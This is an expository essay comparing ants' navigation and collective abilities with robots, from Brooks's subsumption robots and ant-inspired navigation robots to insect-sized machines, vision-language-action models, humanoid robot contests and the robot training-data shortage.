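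No ant in the group understands the puzzle. In a simulation that closely matched the real groups, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls in the direction its part of the load is already moving. With 80 ants pulling, no single newcomer can change the load's course, so the load keeps going and slides along a wall until it reaches an opening. Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence the group's short-term memory. A small group changes direction so often that it repeatedly enters the same dead ends.

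Persistence also has a drawback, because a large group that ignores newcomers will also ignore one that knows the way. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size in ant collectives* (2025) found that groups respond most strongly to a leader at the size where their movement changes from erratic to orderly. The best group size for sliding along walls may therefore not be the best for following a leader.

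### Large groups against a computer model

In August 2026 Feinerman's laboratory reported another study, in which crazy ants carried loads through mazes of varying difficulty. *Unlike humans, ants work better in larger groups* (Paul, 2026) describes how the team 3D-printed the loads and kept them in cat food overnight so that they smelled edible. The researchers increased the weight of the load in proportion to the number of ants, so that large groups wouldn't have an advantage simply because they were stronger. Small and large groups did about equally well in easy mazes, but large groups did better in difficult ones.

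The researchers then compared the ants with a computer model in which gravity pulled the load and random jolts shook it. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) reports that the model matched the ants in easy mazes but did worse than them in hard ones. It improved when the researchers added features of the ants' behaviour, such as pulling at the edges of the load and individual ants briefly changing the load's direction. But the researchers had to adjust the model separately for different mazes, while the ants used the same behaviour in all of them and had no advance information about the layout.

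This result is easy to overstate, because the model was a simple physical simulation and not an AI system. A program with a map of the maze could solve the problem fairly easily. Three numbers describe the position of a flat object on a floor, two for its location and one for its angle. Dividing each number's range into 100 steps gives a million positions, which a computer can search in seconds. The ants' achievement was to get through many different mazes without a map. Feinerman says his team does not yet know how much of this ability lies in the brains of individual ants and how much comes from being in a large group.

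### Where the individual ends and the colony begins

In *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* (2020), Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues had crazy ants carry a load through randomly scattered obstacles. They found that a group could sense its surroundings over a slightly greater distance than a single ant. Increasing the range further brought no benefit in the team's computer simulation, according to eLife. In CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, Feinerman explained that the group's combined motion rolls the load over rocks and keeps it moving towards the nest. With that motion alone, the load would get stuck in dead ends, but individual ants that know the way pull it free.

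The ants holding the load often have poor information about where to go. Fonio, Heyman and colleagues found that a short scent trail near the load guides them (*A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information*, 2016). Other ants clear small debris from the path between the load and the nest, which speeds up delivery. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman found that an ant can do this without ever having encountered the load, even though the clearing looks planned (*Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, 2025).

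Ants use scent trails together with their own memory. *Combining social and private information*, a review of trail-following, describes trails as helping ants that are still learning a route and reassuring ants that already know it.

Nest building depends much more on the colony. In 2016 Anaïs Khuong and colleagues showed that black garden ants are more likely to drop a pellet of soil where other ants have recently dropped theirs, because the pellets carry a chemical that gradually fades. By following this rule, the ants build pillars and then roofs, although no ant has a plan of the nest. Weaver ants build in trees by pulling leaves together and binding them with silk from their larvae. They hold on to one another in chains, and *Superefficient teamwork in weaver ants* found that the average force per ant almost doubled as the team grew. This is probably because some ants pull while others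 grip the surface and stop the leaf from springing back.

Leafcutter ants grow a fungus for food. Large workers cut pieces of leaf and carry them home, and smaller ones chew these into a pulp on which the fungus grows. Workers weed out mould, and some carry bacteria on their bodies that produce antibiotics against it. A young queen takes a pellet of the fungus with her when she leaves to found a new colony. Each worker does only a few of the many steps in this process.

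These achievements belong to different species. Desert ants are outstanding navigators but do not farm fungus, and leafcutters do not stitch leaves together with silk. A fair comparison for a single robot is therefore a single worker of one species, which is still a demanding standard. Ants farm and solve the T-shaped puzzle in groups, so those abilities should be compared with what a team of robots can do.

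### When ants go wrong

An ant's methods work in the conditions in which they evolved but can fail badly outside them. Crazy ants will drag a piece of plastic home if it smells of cat food. A desert ant fitted with stilts in the middle of a trip walks past where its nest should be, because it did not evolve to handle a sudden increase in leg length.

The best-known failure is the ant mill. Many army ants are almost blind and find their way by following the scent trail of those in front, which normally keeps the colony together. But if a group loses contact with the main column, its leaders may come across their own trail and follow it. The ants then walk in a circle, and each lap strengthens the scent that keeps them there. The naturalist William Beebe described a mill in British Guiana in 1921 that was about 370 metres round, and each lap took an ant two and a half hours. The mill continued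 for two days, and many of the ants died.

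## Robots tested against ants and other insects

In January 1985 the roboticist Rodney Brooks started a project at MIT to build robots that could cope on their own in changing surroundings. He planned to match simple animals before attempting anything like human reasoning. In *MIT Mobile Robots*, Flynn and Brooks (1987) wrote that their approach could achieve "insect level" intelligence.

Brooks took this order of work from the history of life. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) wrote that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects 450 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple to add once a creature can move around and react to what it senses. This is close to Moravec's explanation of his paradox, but the timeline only weakly supports Brooks's conclusion. There were no animals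 for most of those 3.5 billion years, so the time before insects appeared is little evidence of how hard it is to walk or see.

### Layers instead of a central model

Earlier mobile robots, such as Shakey, built a description of the room from sensor data, planned a series of actions, and then carried them out. Brooks left out the central description because he thought "the world is its own best model", always complete and up to date. His robots had several layers of simple control circuits, each connecting sensors to motors. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower one kept working if the higher one failed. He called this design the subsumption architecture.

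His first robot, Allen, had three layers:

1. The lowest layer avoided obstacles. Allen measured distances with sonar, and the program treated every echo as a push away from the object, with a strength proportional to 1/d², where d is the distance. An object half as far away therefore pushed four times as hard. Allen moved in the direction of the combined push.
2. The second layer chose a random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the pushes, so that Allen wandered without hitting anything.
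3. The third layer looked for a distant place and steered towards it, correcting for any detours that the obstacle layer had caused.

A later robot, Herbert, wandered through offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its circuits did not send messages to each other. One circuit found a can and drove the robot up to it. When the arm's circuits detected that the wheels had stopped, they began to move the arm. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam of infrared light between its fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert took it and pulled back its arm as usual, because the program had no plan that the interruption could upset.

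Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing 1 kilogram, was the most like an insect. The lowest layers of its program made it stand up and walk without sensing anything. Further layers let it adjust to rough ground using force sensors, lift its feet over obstacles using whiskers, and follow people by their body heat. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Drop That Swatter*, Genghis had 57 behaviour circuits, of which only five coordinated the robot as a whole. No part of the program recorded where all the legs were.

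*Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study named after one of Brooks's papers, quotes his reply to critics who thought he opposed any internal model of the world. He said he allowed "partial models of the world" and rejected only the traditional kind. His robot Toto, built by Maja Matarić, had a map. Each time it recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or corridor, it assigned a small circuit to that place and linked it to the circuits for neighbouring places. Matarić later added a rough estimate of position based on Toto's compass headings, which helped it tell similar places apart.

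### How far Brooks got

Brooks complained that audiences always asked whether his robots could do some further task, which he thought was as unfair as denying that an elephant is intelligent because it can't play chess. That is a good defence of building robots one step at a time, but a robot at insect level should be able to do what insects do, and none of his could feed itself. Attila, the planned successor to Genghis, was to walk for about 30 minutes on its batteries and then recharge them from solar cells for four and a half hours, so it could walk only a tenth of the time.

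Adding more layers was also difficult. In 1990 Brooks's list of unsolved problems included getting more than about a dozen behaviours to work together and automating the design of new ones. An ant has far more than a dozen behaviours, and Brooks's team had to design each robot behaviour by hand. He nevertheless moved on in 1993 to Cog, a robot with a humanlike upper body, before any of his robots had an insect's range of behaviour.

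Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, wrote that AI "just does not seem as present or aware as even a simple animal". He partly blamed the weak computers of the early years. But in *The Deep Question*, an interview with the website Edge, he also worried that researchers might be missing something about the biology and chemistry of living things, because no lifelike robot came close to an animal in robustness or performance.

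The programme did better commercially. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. He writes in *Peer Review* that the layered design led directly to the Roomba, of which iRobot had sold more than 30 million by then. He says the design also led to the behaviour trees that now control characters in many video games. Floor cleaning suited his method because it takes only a few behaviours, and the owner can empty the bin and free the robot when it gets stuck.

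### Does intelligence need a body?

Brooks's robots tested the idea that AI progressed slowly partly because most AI programs had no body. Mitchell calls the belief that "intelligence is all in the brain" a fallacy. According to this belief, the brain works like a computer, and the body only supplies its input and carries out its commands. Newell and Simon assumed this when they proposed in 1976 that a system for manipulating symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence. Mitchell thinks most neural network researchers assume it too, since their networks take in data passively instead of acting in the world.

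Mitchell draws her evidence from neuroscience, psychology and linguistics. The brain circuits for thinking are richly connected to those for sensing and movement, and abstract thought seems to use the brain's maps of space and the body. People also talk about abstract things in physical terms, as when they speak of grasping an idea or falling into debt. Mitchell adds that emotions and social biases, which AI researchers tend to regard as obstacles to reason, may be part of what makes human intelligence possible.

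All this evidence is about people, and a machine might acquire the same abilities in another way. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a 1993 reply to Brooks, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, even research on complete agents in real environments. An operating system or a database is a real environment too, and a program that acts in one is much cheaper to build and experiment with than a robot.

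Events since then favour Etzioni. AI agents now write software and prove famous conjectures without ever having had a body. A defender of embodiment can reply that these systems gained human experience second-hand, from text written by people with bodies. But if that is enough, a machine can do without a body when it has a record of what people have learned, as it already does for mathematics.

A body is more clearly necessary for learning physical skills, since someone or something has to find out what happens when a hand squeezes a wet sponge. But a body is not enough. Brooks's robots had bodies and acted in real offices, and they still fell far short of insects.

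### Robots that find their way like ants

Brooks borrowed the general idea of an insect but not its anatomy. At about the same time, Beer, Chiel and Sterling, in *A Biological Perspective*, argued that designers should copy the nervous systems of simple animals more directly, and they built an artificial nervous system for a simulated insect. Biologists then began to use robots to test their theories. By 2000 there was a robot cricket that found a male by his song, and a group of robots that built a wall like those ants build. Webb (2000), in *What does robotics offer animal behavior?*, asked whether such machines improved understanding of animals or just attracted attention. One argument that they do help is that a robot has to cope with slipping wheels and moving clouds, which a theorist can easily leave out of a simulation.

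Ants navigate by combining path integration with remembered views, but engineers have mostly tested the two separately. In the 1990s, researchers in Zurich built Sahabot, a robot that used path integration in the Tunisian desert, where the team's biologists studied *Cataglyphis* ants. It took its direction from polarised light, as the ants do, and measured distance by the turning of its wheels. It weighed about 8 kilograms, roughly 800,000 times as much as an ant.

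AntBot is a six-legged walking robot that weighs 2.3 kilograms. Julien Dupeyroux, Julien Serres and Stéphane Viollet reported in 2019 that it could judge direction with only two ultraviolet light sensors behind rotating polarising filters. It measured distance by combining its stride count with the movement of the ground across another sensor. After trips of up to 14 metres, which is short for a desert ant, it returned with an average error of less than 10 centimetres.

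Antcar is a small four-wheeled robot used to test memory for views. Gattaux and colleagues drove it around a starting point by hand while path integration labelled each camera image with the direction home. A model of the mushroom body learned these images and then guided the robot back. Misiek and colleagues report that in three trials of nest recognition, Antcar stopped 0, 0.02 and 1.04 metres from the nest. The first two results were excellent, but an ant that stopped a metre from its nest would still have to search for the entrance.

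Recognising a route is harder in vegetation than on open ground because clumps of grass look much alike and the wind moves the leaves. Le Zhu and colleagues tackled this problem in 2023 with an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each point instead of taking whole pictures. They fed the recordings to a model of the mushroom body on a neuromorphic computer, whose chips imitate the way neurons signal. The University of Sheffield's *Farm robots inspired by ant brains* reports positive results from tests that included muddy, uneven fields. The model recognised a route more reliably than a standard method when the robot repeated it or travelled slightly to one side. But the model worked from recordings and did not steer the robot, so the study did not test whether it could follow a route.

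### A robot that makes learning walks

In all these experiments, people decided what the robot should learn and when, whereas young ants decide this for themselves on their learning walks. In November 2026 Misiek and colleagues reported the first robot to do something similar, using their model in which the mismatch between path integration and remembered views controls the walk.

The model had already worked in simulation, but controllers often perform worse on physical robots, a problem known as the reality gap. The team used a four-wheeled, 15-kilogram robot about half a metre wide. It measured distance with its wheels and direction with a motion sensor, and it had an all-round camera. A satellite receiver recorded the robot's true position, but the robot did not use it to navigate. On a lawn at the University of Sussex, the team copied Fleischmann's desert experiment at twice the size,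 with three white cylinders 4 metres from a marked "nest".

The visual part of the model was small. It shrank each picture to 10 by 10 points and passed it to 20,000 simulated mushroom body neurons, of which 1 per cent responded to any one view. Eight output neurons, each standing for a different direction, then indicated the way home. During a walk, the robot did the following:

1. It set off in a random direction and kept comparing the two estimates of where the nest was.
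2. If they differed by less than 25 degrees, it moved outwards. Otherwise it spiralled round the nest.
3. It added up the disagreement as it went, counting 180 degrees as 1 and smaller angles in proportion. Whenever the total since its last full turn reached 15, it stopped, turned once on the spot and stored about five pictures, each labelled with the direction home according to path integration.
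4. When the total for the whole walk reached 200, it went home by path integration.

The team trained six agents, which were copies of the program that each started on the same robot with no memories. They recorded 44 learning walks and 54 homing tests over two cloudy days in August. For each test, they moved the robot 12 metres from the nest and let it search for at least 90 seconds using only remembered views.

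| Average for the six agents | First walk or test | Fifth and later |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest distance from the nest | 4.2 m | 15.2 m |
| Length of walk | 34 m | 62 m |
| Full turns per minute | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Disagreement between the two estimates | 86.5° | 35.7° |
| Distance from the nest to the centre of the search, in homing tests | 13.9 m | 1.8 m |

The fall from 86.5 to 35.7 degrees is in the difference between the two estimates, not in the homing error. If the visual estimate were a guess, the average difference would be 90 degrees, so the robot's visual memory was nearly useless on the first walk. The homing tests are better evidence of learning. In the first, the robot searched around a point further from the nest than where it had started.

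The team also moved the cylinders 4 metres to the north-west, and the robot's search moved in the same direction. When they took the cylinders away, it still searched near the nest, so it must have learned something from the trees and buildings as well. They tried this with only two of the agents.

At the end of its learning walks, the robot's path integration was off by an average of 2.1 metres after 51.8 metres of travel. Misiek and colleagues compare this with a median error of 5.9 metres for desert ants after 50 metres. This comparison may overstate the robot's accuracy relative to the ants, because its walks looped and rarely took it far from the nest. Other experiments on the same species found that an ant's uncertainty depends on its distance from home, not on how far it has walked.

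A person still had to press a button to start each walk and each test, move the robot to the release point, and return it to the exact position of the nest. There they reset its path integration to zero and pressed another button to store the new views in long-term memory. Without the resets, errors from one walk would have carried over into the next. An ant resets its own path integration when it enters the nest. Path integration brought the robot close to the nest, but the robot could not reliably detect that it had arrived.

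The robot also never finished learning, whereas ants make a limited number of learning walks and then forage tens or hundreds of metres away. The robot's longest walk took it 27 metres from the nest. Each agent's training lasted less than an hour, so the experiment did not test whether its memories would still work the next morning, when the shadows had moved. But the experiment still showed that a simple rule can produce walks that develop much as an ant's do, on a real lawn with slipping wheels and changing light.

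### Robots the size of insects

Misiek and colleagues' 15-kilogram robot has about 1.5 million times the mass of a desert ant. It needed to be that large to carry a big battery and roll over small obstacles that would have stopped a smaller machine, though an ant manages without either advantage.

Small robots are hard to power because halving a robot's length cuts its volume, and the room for a battery, to an eighth. In *Embodied Intelligence for Advanced Bioinspired Microrobotics*, Pérez-Arancibia (2025) therefore recommends designing the body to do some of the work that electronics would do in a larger machine. His laboratory at Washington State University has built several robots this way, and other groups have built small flying robots.

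| | Mass | Source of power | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert ant | About 10 mg | Food | Its own brain |
| MiniBug, a crawler | 10 mg | External | External |
| RoBeetle, a crawler | 88 mg | Methanol it carries | Mechanical, with no electronics |
| Bee⁺⁺, a flier | 95 mg | External | External computer |
| SPARQ, a crawler | 500 mg | Battery it carries | Electronics it carries |
| MIT's flier of 2025 | About 750 mg | External | External computer |

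MiniBug weighs as much as an ant only because it doesn't carry its battery and controller. SPARQ carries both and weighs as much as 50 ants. Pérez-Arancibia calls SPARQ the lightest autonomous crawler so far, although his own RoBeetle is lighter and also carries everything it needs.

RoBeetle's muscle is a wire that shortens when hot and stretches again when it cools. Methanol reacts on the wire's platinum coating, heating the wire. As the wire shortens, it moves the legs and closes a valve that shuts off the fuel. The wire then cools, the valve opens and the cycle repeats, so the same part serves as muscle, sensor and controller. This saves a lot of weight, but the robot can only crawl forwards and cannot steer.

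Methanol contains about 20 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 0.9 to 1.3 for the best lithium-ion batteries. Sugar, which ants run on, contains about 17, more than ten times as much as the same weight of battery. RoBeetle can crawl for up to about two hours on a full tank of methanol, though its muscle wastes most of the energy as heat. Flying robots need even more power. MIT's robot hovered for about 1,000 seconds in 2025, many times longer than earlier robots of its kind, but it drew its power through a wire.

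In December 2025 researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described swimming robots smaller than a grain of salt, with solar cells and a processor on board. The robots use less than a millionth of a watt, which is only enough for very simple programs, and they move in liquid, where they don't have to support their own weight. No robot as light as an ant can walk over gravel, see where it is going and find its way home on its own power.

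### Simulated flies

A simulated insect needs no battery, so researchers can test a copy of its brain without first building a tiny body. The best copies are of fly brains. Philip Shiu's model, based on the fly's connectome (the map of connections between its neurons), did not include a body.

In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a detailed simulation of a fruit fly's body that walks and flies with realistic movements. Ordinary neural networks controlled the body. They learned by trial and error, and their connections did not follow those in a fly's brain. The simulation showed that a program can control a simulated fly's body, but it did not show that a fly's own wiring could.

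In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain, based on the connectome, to a simulated body. The virtual fly walked towards food, cleaned its antennae and fed. The brain model determined which of these it did and influenced its direction, but separate programs calculated the leg movements. The developers needed these programs partly because the brain map they used ends at the neck. A fly's leg movements depend on circuits in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, and maps that join the brain to the cord appeared only in 2025.

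A simulated fly of this kind can produce a few suitable responses when its designers supply the right stimulus. It does not learn from experience, get hungry as the day passes, or change its behaviour in response to hormones as a real fly does. Its simulated world is also very simple. Nobody has shown that such a fly could survive for an afternoon in a simulation with realistic weather, predators and rotting fruit.

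### Should robots copy insect brains?

In *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, Marshall and Barron (2024) argue that engineers should learn more from insects. The transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models, and many companies now train transformers to control robots. Marshall and Barron acknowledge striking early progress in movement and handling objects. But they expect the cost of data and computing to keep growing, and they think these systems will remain unreliable in situations unlike their training data.

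Marshall and Barron compare a transformer with a honeybee. A bee has fewer than a million neurons and probably fewer than half a billion synapses, while the language models they mention have between 8 billion and 405 billion adjustable values. Yet a bee can fly without practice, and after about twenty minutes of learning flights it can find its way around the hive. They attribute this to the structure of the bee's brain. A transformer starts out as many copies of the same general-purpose block, whereas an insect's brain has specialised regions that suit regular features of the world, such as a compass circuit laid out like the circle of directions it represents.

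The Sussex robot supports part of their case. Each agent learned its surroundings from about 330 tiny pictures, using the robot's small onboard computer. A network without this built-in structure would probably have needed many more examples. But the robot learned only to find one spot on a lawn, and the same structure would not help it pick anything up.

Several objections apply to the broader argument:

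- The bee's twenty minutes leave out most of its training. Marshall and Barron themselves say that evolution "pre-trained" animal brains on a planetary scale, and a fair comparison would count this.
- A bee cannot follow spoken instructions or fold a towel. Developers use very large models partly because they want robots that can do both.
- Marshall and Barron write that transformers do no reasoning. Language models have since helped to prove famous conjectures, so this claim has held up badly.
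- Sutton's bitter lesson counts against building in this kind of structure. Marshall and Barron want researchers to reconsider that lesson.

Marshall also works for Opteran, a company that sells navigation software based on insect brains, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

The bitter lesson is a weaker argument against copying insect brains than it seems, because it concerns researchers' own ideas, while insect brains were produced by evolution's search. But engineers can copy only the circuits they understand. They understand the insect compass well enough to build one, but they know much less about how an ant decides to stop foraging, drop a load or fight. For now, insect brains are a good source of designs for navigation but not for the rest of a robot's behaviour.

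### Comparing robots and ants skill by skill

The table compares ants with the best evidence for robots of any size. It covers only what a single worker does.

| Skill | What robots have done | Compared with an ant |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to a point with outside help | A satellite receiver with correction signals is typically accurate to 1.4 cm | Better |
| Returning by path integration | AntBot missed by less than 10 cm on average after up to 14 m | About equal on short trips |
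| Learning the nest's surroundings | The robot of Misiek and colleagues searched about 1.8 m from the nest, and a person reset it after each walk | Worse |
| Following a route through vegetation | Zhu's model recognised routes but did not steer | Worse |
| Walking over rough ground | The four-legged ANYmal completed a mountain trail in 2022 without falling, with a person directing it | About equal for large robots, worse for ant-sized ones |
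| Picking up unfamiliar objects | Herbert took drink cans, and newer robots handle many more objects but often fail with new ones | Worse |
| Keeping itself supplied with energy | Most robots need a charger, and Attila's design allowed one hour of walking in ten | Worse |
| Switching between many activities | Brooks's robots combined about a dozen behaviours | Much worse |

How robots compare with ants on rough ground depends on whether roughness is measured relative to body size. A large robot can step over a pebble that an ant has to climb. Relative to its size, an ant walks over much rougher ground than ANYmal did, and it chooses its own route.

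Only robots large enough to carry a modern robot computer and its battery have more computing power than an ant, and no robot weighing 10 milligrams comes close to an ant's computing power.

Some robots have also matched ants at a single skill. The best example is path integration over short distances, because experimenters have measured the errors of both robots and ants. Robots may next match ants at learning the way home by sight, if they can learn to detect that they have arrived.

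No robot comes close to matching an ant's range of behaviour. A test could leave a robot outdoors in a place its designers had never seen, where it would have to find small objects and bring them back to a base. It would have to find its own energy and work without human help. A week would be long enough, since a desert ant survives for only about six days on average after it starts foraging.

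## Why general-purpose robots still fail at everyday tasks

Engineers built AntBot and the Sussex robot for a single purpose, finding the way home. A general-purpose robot would do whatever its owner asked, in a house or workplace it had never seen. Most companies trying to build one use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. By 2026 robots controlled this way could fold shirts and make espresso, but they were not reliable enough to run a household unsupervised.

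### How a vision-language-action model works

Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from the web to describe pictures and answer questions about them, then train it on recordings of robots at work. In most recordings, a person guides the robot's arms through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Somebody labels each recording with an instruction, such as "open the fridge door". The network learns to predict the recorded movements, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

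Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of this kind from the American company Physical Intelligence. Training adjusts the model to make the average of this quantity as large as possible, at least approximately:

log p(a | o, c)

Here a is a short sequence of recorded movements, o is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors registered just before, c is the instruction and any other context, and p is the probability the model gives to those movements. The model therefore does well in training if it predicts what the demonstrator did, and the formula doesn't measure whether the shirt ends up folded.

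When a robot uses π0.7, the following happens several times a second:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the joints, and some images from the previous few seconds.
2. It also receives a short instruction for the next part of the task. Another network can produce this by breaking up a broad request such as "clean the kitchen", or a person can give it.
3. An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, for example with the gripper on the fridge handle. It makes a new picture at least every four seconds.
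4. The model starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 commands, which last one second on most of the robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model predicts again from new images.

Starting from random numbers lets the model choose between different ways of doing a task. If half the demonstrators moved an arm to the left of a cup and half to the right, a network that averaged their movements would hit the cup. Clumsy demonstrations cause a similar problem, so people scored the recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes. In use, the model always gets a request for quality 5 and no mistakes. These labels let the team train on failed attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them.

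Humanoids often have a separate controller for balance. In *CLIFT* (2026), the vision-language-action model sets targets for the arms and hands, as well as a walking speed and direction. A controller that learned by trial and error then works out how to move all the joints so that the robot doesn't fall over. The model plans 1.6 seconds at a time and makes a new plan only when the robot has finished the old one, so it may respond late if something slips out of the robot's hand.

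### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Developers test these models on different robots and tasks, so their success rates can't be used to rank them. Besides π0.7, the table includes the model from Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) and two research systems for humanoids, *TAO-DA* (2026) and *EATR-Stereo* (2026).

| Source | Test | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | Tasks in the training data | Not given | Often over 90 per cent |
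| Ai and colleagues | New tasks, or familiar tasks on a robot that had no training in them | Not given | 60 to 80 per cent |
| Google DeepMind | Tasks on two types of robot that were new to the model, after further training | Not given | 53.3 and 75.6 per cent |
| *TAO-DA* | Tasks using one arm | 20 per condition | 88.4 per cent |
| *EATR-Stereo* | Walking to a bottle, grasping it and completing the task | 20 | 60 per cent |

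π0.7's most impressive result is folding a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The training data contained no examples of these arms folding anything, and the model found a different way of gripping the cloth that suited them better. It succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, as did ten experienced operators controlling the arms remotely. The operators made 30 attempts and had never folded a shirt with those arms before. People using their own hands would hardly ever fail, so the robot is still less reliable than a person. The test was also limited to shirts that started flat on the table.

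Longer tasks were harder. π0.7 failed when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but the robot could load the fryer if a person talked it through steps such as "pick up the sweet potato". Ai and colleagues then trained a network on these spoken instructions, and the network could guide the robot about as well as the person had. They warn that their training data are so large and varied that they cannot be sure which tasks are new to the robot.

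Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a similar drop on unfamiliar tasks. The model's score for progress through a task was 0.83 on familiar tasks but 0.54 when the task required new movements. Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a successor can control a whole humanoid and use five-fingered hands to tie knots and seal plastic bags, but gave no success rates.

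Average scores can also hide where a robot fails. The *EATR-Stereo* robot grasped the bottle in all 20 trials but completed the whole task in only 12. Its success rate averaged 80 per cent across the stages, but was 60 per cent for the complete task, which is what the user wants done.

### A general-purpose AI model controls robots

In October 2026 a research team tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, could control robots without changing its connection strengths. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports results from 12 standard tests, mostly of handling objects and navigating in simulation. Before most tests, the model studied the demonstrations that developers normally use for training and wrote itself notes and small programs. On most tests it matched or beat the best published results, including those of models built for robots.

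On one test of precise handling, the model's success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9 per cent, when it could take ten times the usual number of steps. It used the extra steps to notice mistakes and try again. Its success rates were lowest on long household activities and long routes, because it lost track of its progress through many small tasks.

The team also tried the model on eight real robot setups. It was good at picking up objects from a table, and it moved the camera to get a better view. Cloth, precise contact and long tasks remained difficult. Extra steps helped less than in simulation, since a real robot can break things or wear out its motors. In a further simulated test, the model sometimes failed to keep track of a refrigerator door it had left open. Objects could also move while it was selecting its next action. Even simple tasks took far too much time and money for commercial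 use.

### The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, included both sports and work tasks. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) reports that they attracted 2,056 robots. The 400-metre record for large robots fell in one year from 88.03 seconds to 38.15, faster than any person has run. The robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds (*A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games*, People's Daily, 2026), while Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58 seconds.

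The work contests were closer to what a general-purpose robot would have to do. In one, robots picked up snacks with tongs, put them in a microwave and turned the dial, according to *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026). In the household contest, held in a flat, 38 teams tried to tidy a living room, fold clothes, and wash and hang up laundry. A robot also had to stop mid-chore to take in a parcel, then resume where it had left off, according to Tao's *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026). If a person intervened at any point, the judges treated the whole run as remote-controlled and counted it at half weight.

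This is a better test than a demonstration video because it includes interruptions and penalises human help. The test still covered only one flat, with a known list of chores. Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, wrote in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot could yet reliably do a whole load of laundry, from carrying the basket to the machine through to ironing.

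### The shortage of training data

Language models learn from text that already exists, and robots have no equivalent. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) compares a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with a large shared collection of robot data containing 1 million episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task.

In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large AI model. The Stanford figure of 15 trillion tokens gives a similar result. That is about 11 trillion words, which would take about 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute, day and night. If each robot episode lasts 30 seconds, a person watching without a break could see all one million episodes in less than a year.

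These figures illustrate the gap but do not measure how much data a robot needs. A second of video contains far more raw information than a second of reading, though much of it is repetitive. Some companies have much larger private collections. In November 2025 the American start-up Generalist AI reported having 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years.

The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots*, published in August 2026, cites an estimate that a robot would need 100 million hours of training to do a wide variety of daily tasks. China had 53 centres where people demonstrate tasks for robots, at a cost of 500 to 700 yuan an hour. At that price, the training would cost 50 to 70 billion yuan, or roughly $7 billion to $10 billion. One robot learning to pour coffee produced three useful hours for every eight it worked, mostly because of errors, so the full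 cost could be more than twice as high.

Up to 70 per cent of the humanoids made in China in the first half of 2026, or about 13,000, may have gone to data-collection centres. If each provided three useful hours a day, they would take seven years to reach 100 million hours. Governments and large companies could afford this, so if the estimate is right, the data shortage is expensive to fix but not permanent. But nobody has yet built a general-purpose robot that does everyday tasks reliably, so the real requirement could be much higher or lower.

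Recording people is cheaper. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of data in two years from people wearing sensors at work. The Economist considers such data far less useful, because human limbs and robot limbs move differently. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for particular jobs, then collecting data while they work. He co-founded a company that does this with parcel-sorting robots, so he has an interest in the approach, but one advantage is that customers pay for the data collection.

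### Hands and touch

More recordings will not help a robot learn a skill if they leave out the information the skill depends on. A person pulling a shirt from under a towel can feel whether the shirt is coming free or about to tear. π0.7 receives camera images and joint positions but no touch measurements, and its robots have simple two-part grippers instead of fingers.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and can bend in roughly two dozen ways, according to Newman. Some robot hands can bend in more ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip. But no robot hand combines this flexibility and sensitivity with the strength and durability of a human hand, and the tiny sensors do not survive heavy use.

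The Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson showed how much people depend on touch by numbing a volunteer's fingertips. Lighting a match then took her about four times as long, although she could still see and move her fingers normally. She still succeeded, which suggests that sight can partly replace touch if speed does not matter. The π0.7 robots also use cameras in place of touch when they fold shirts.

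### From simulation to real robots

A simulated robot can practise thousands of times faster than a real one without breaking anything, but what it learns is hard to transfer to a physical robot. This problem is called the reality gap. Engineers have largely worked around it for walking. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that most modern humanoids use walking controllers trained in simulation. He also said that better hardware and algorithms have made robots fall less often.

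Engineers usually vary the simulation during training, changing the robot's weight, the friction of the floor and the delay in the motors. A controller that works in all these versions has a good chance of working on the real robot, whose exact properties nobody knows. This method works well for feet on a hard floor because the simulation only has to model a few forces accurately, at a few points of contact.

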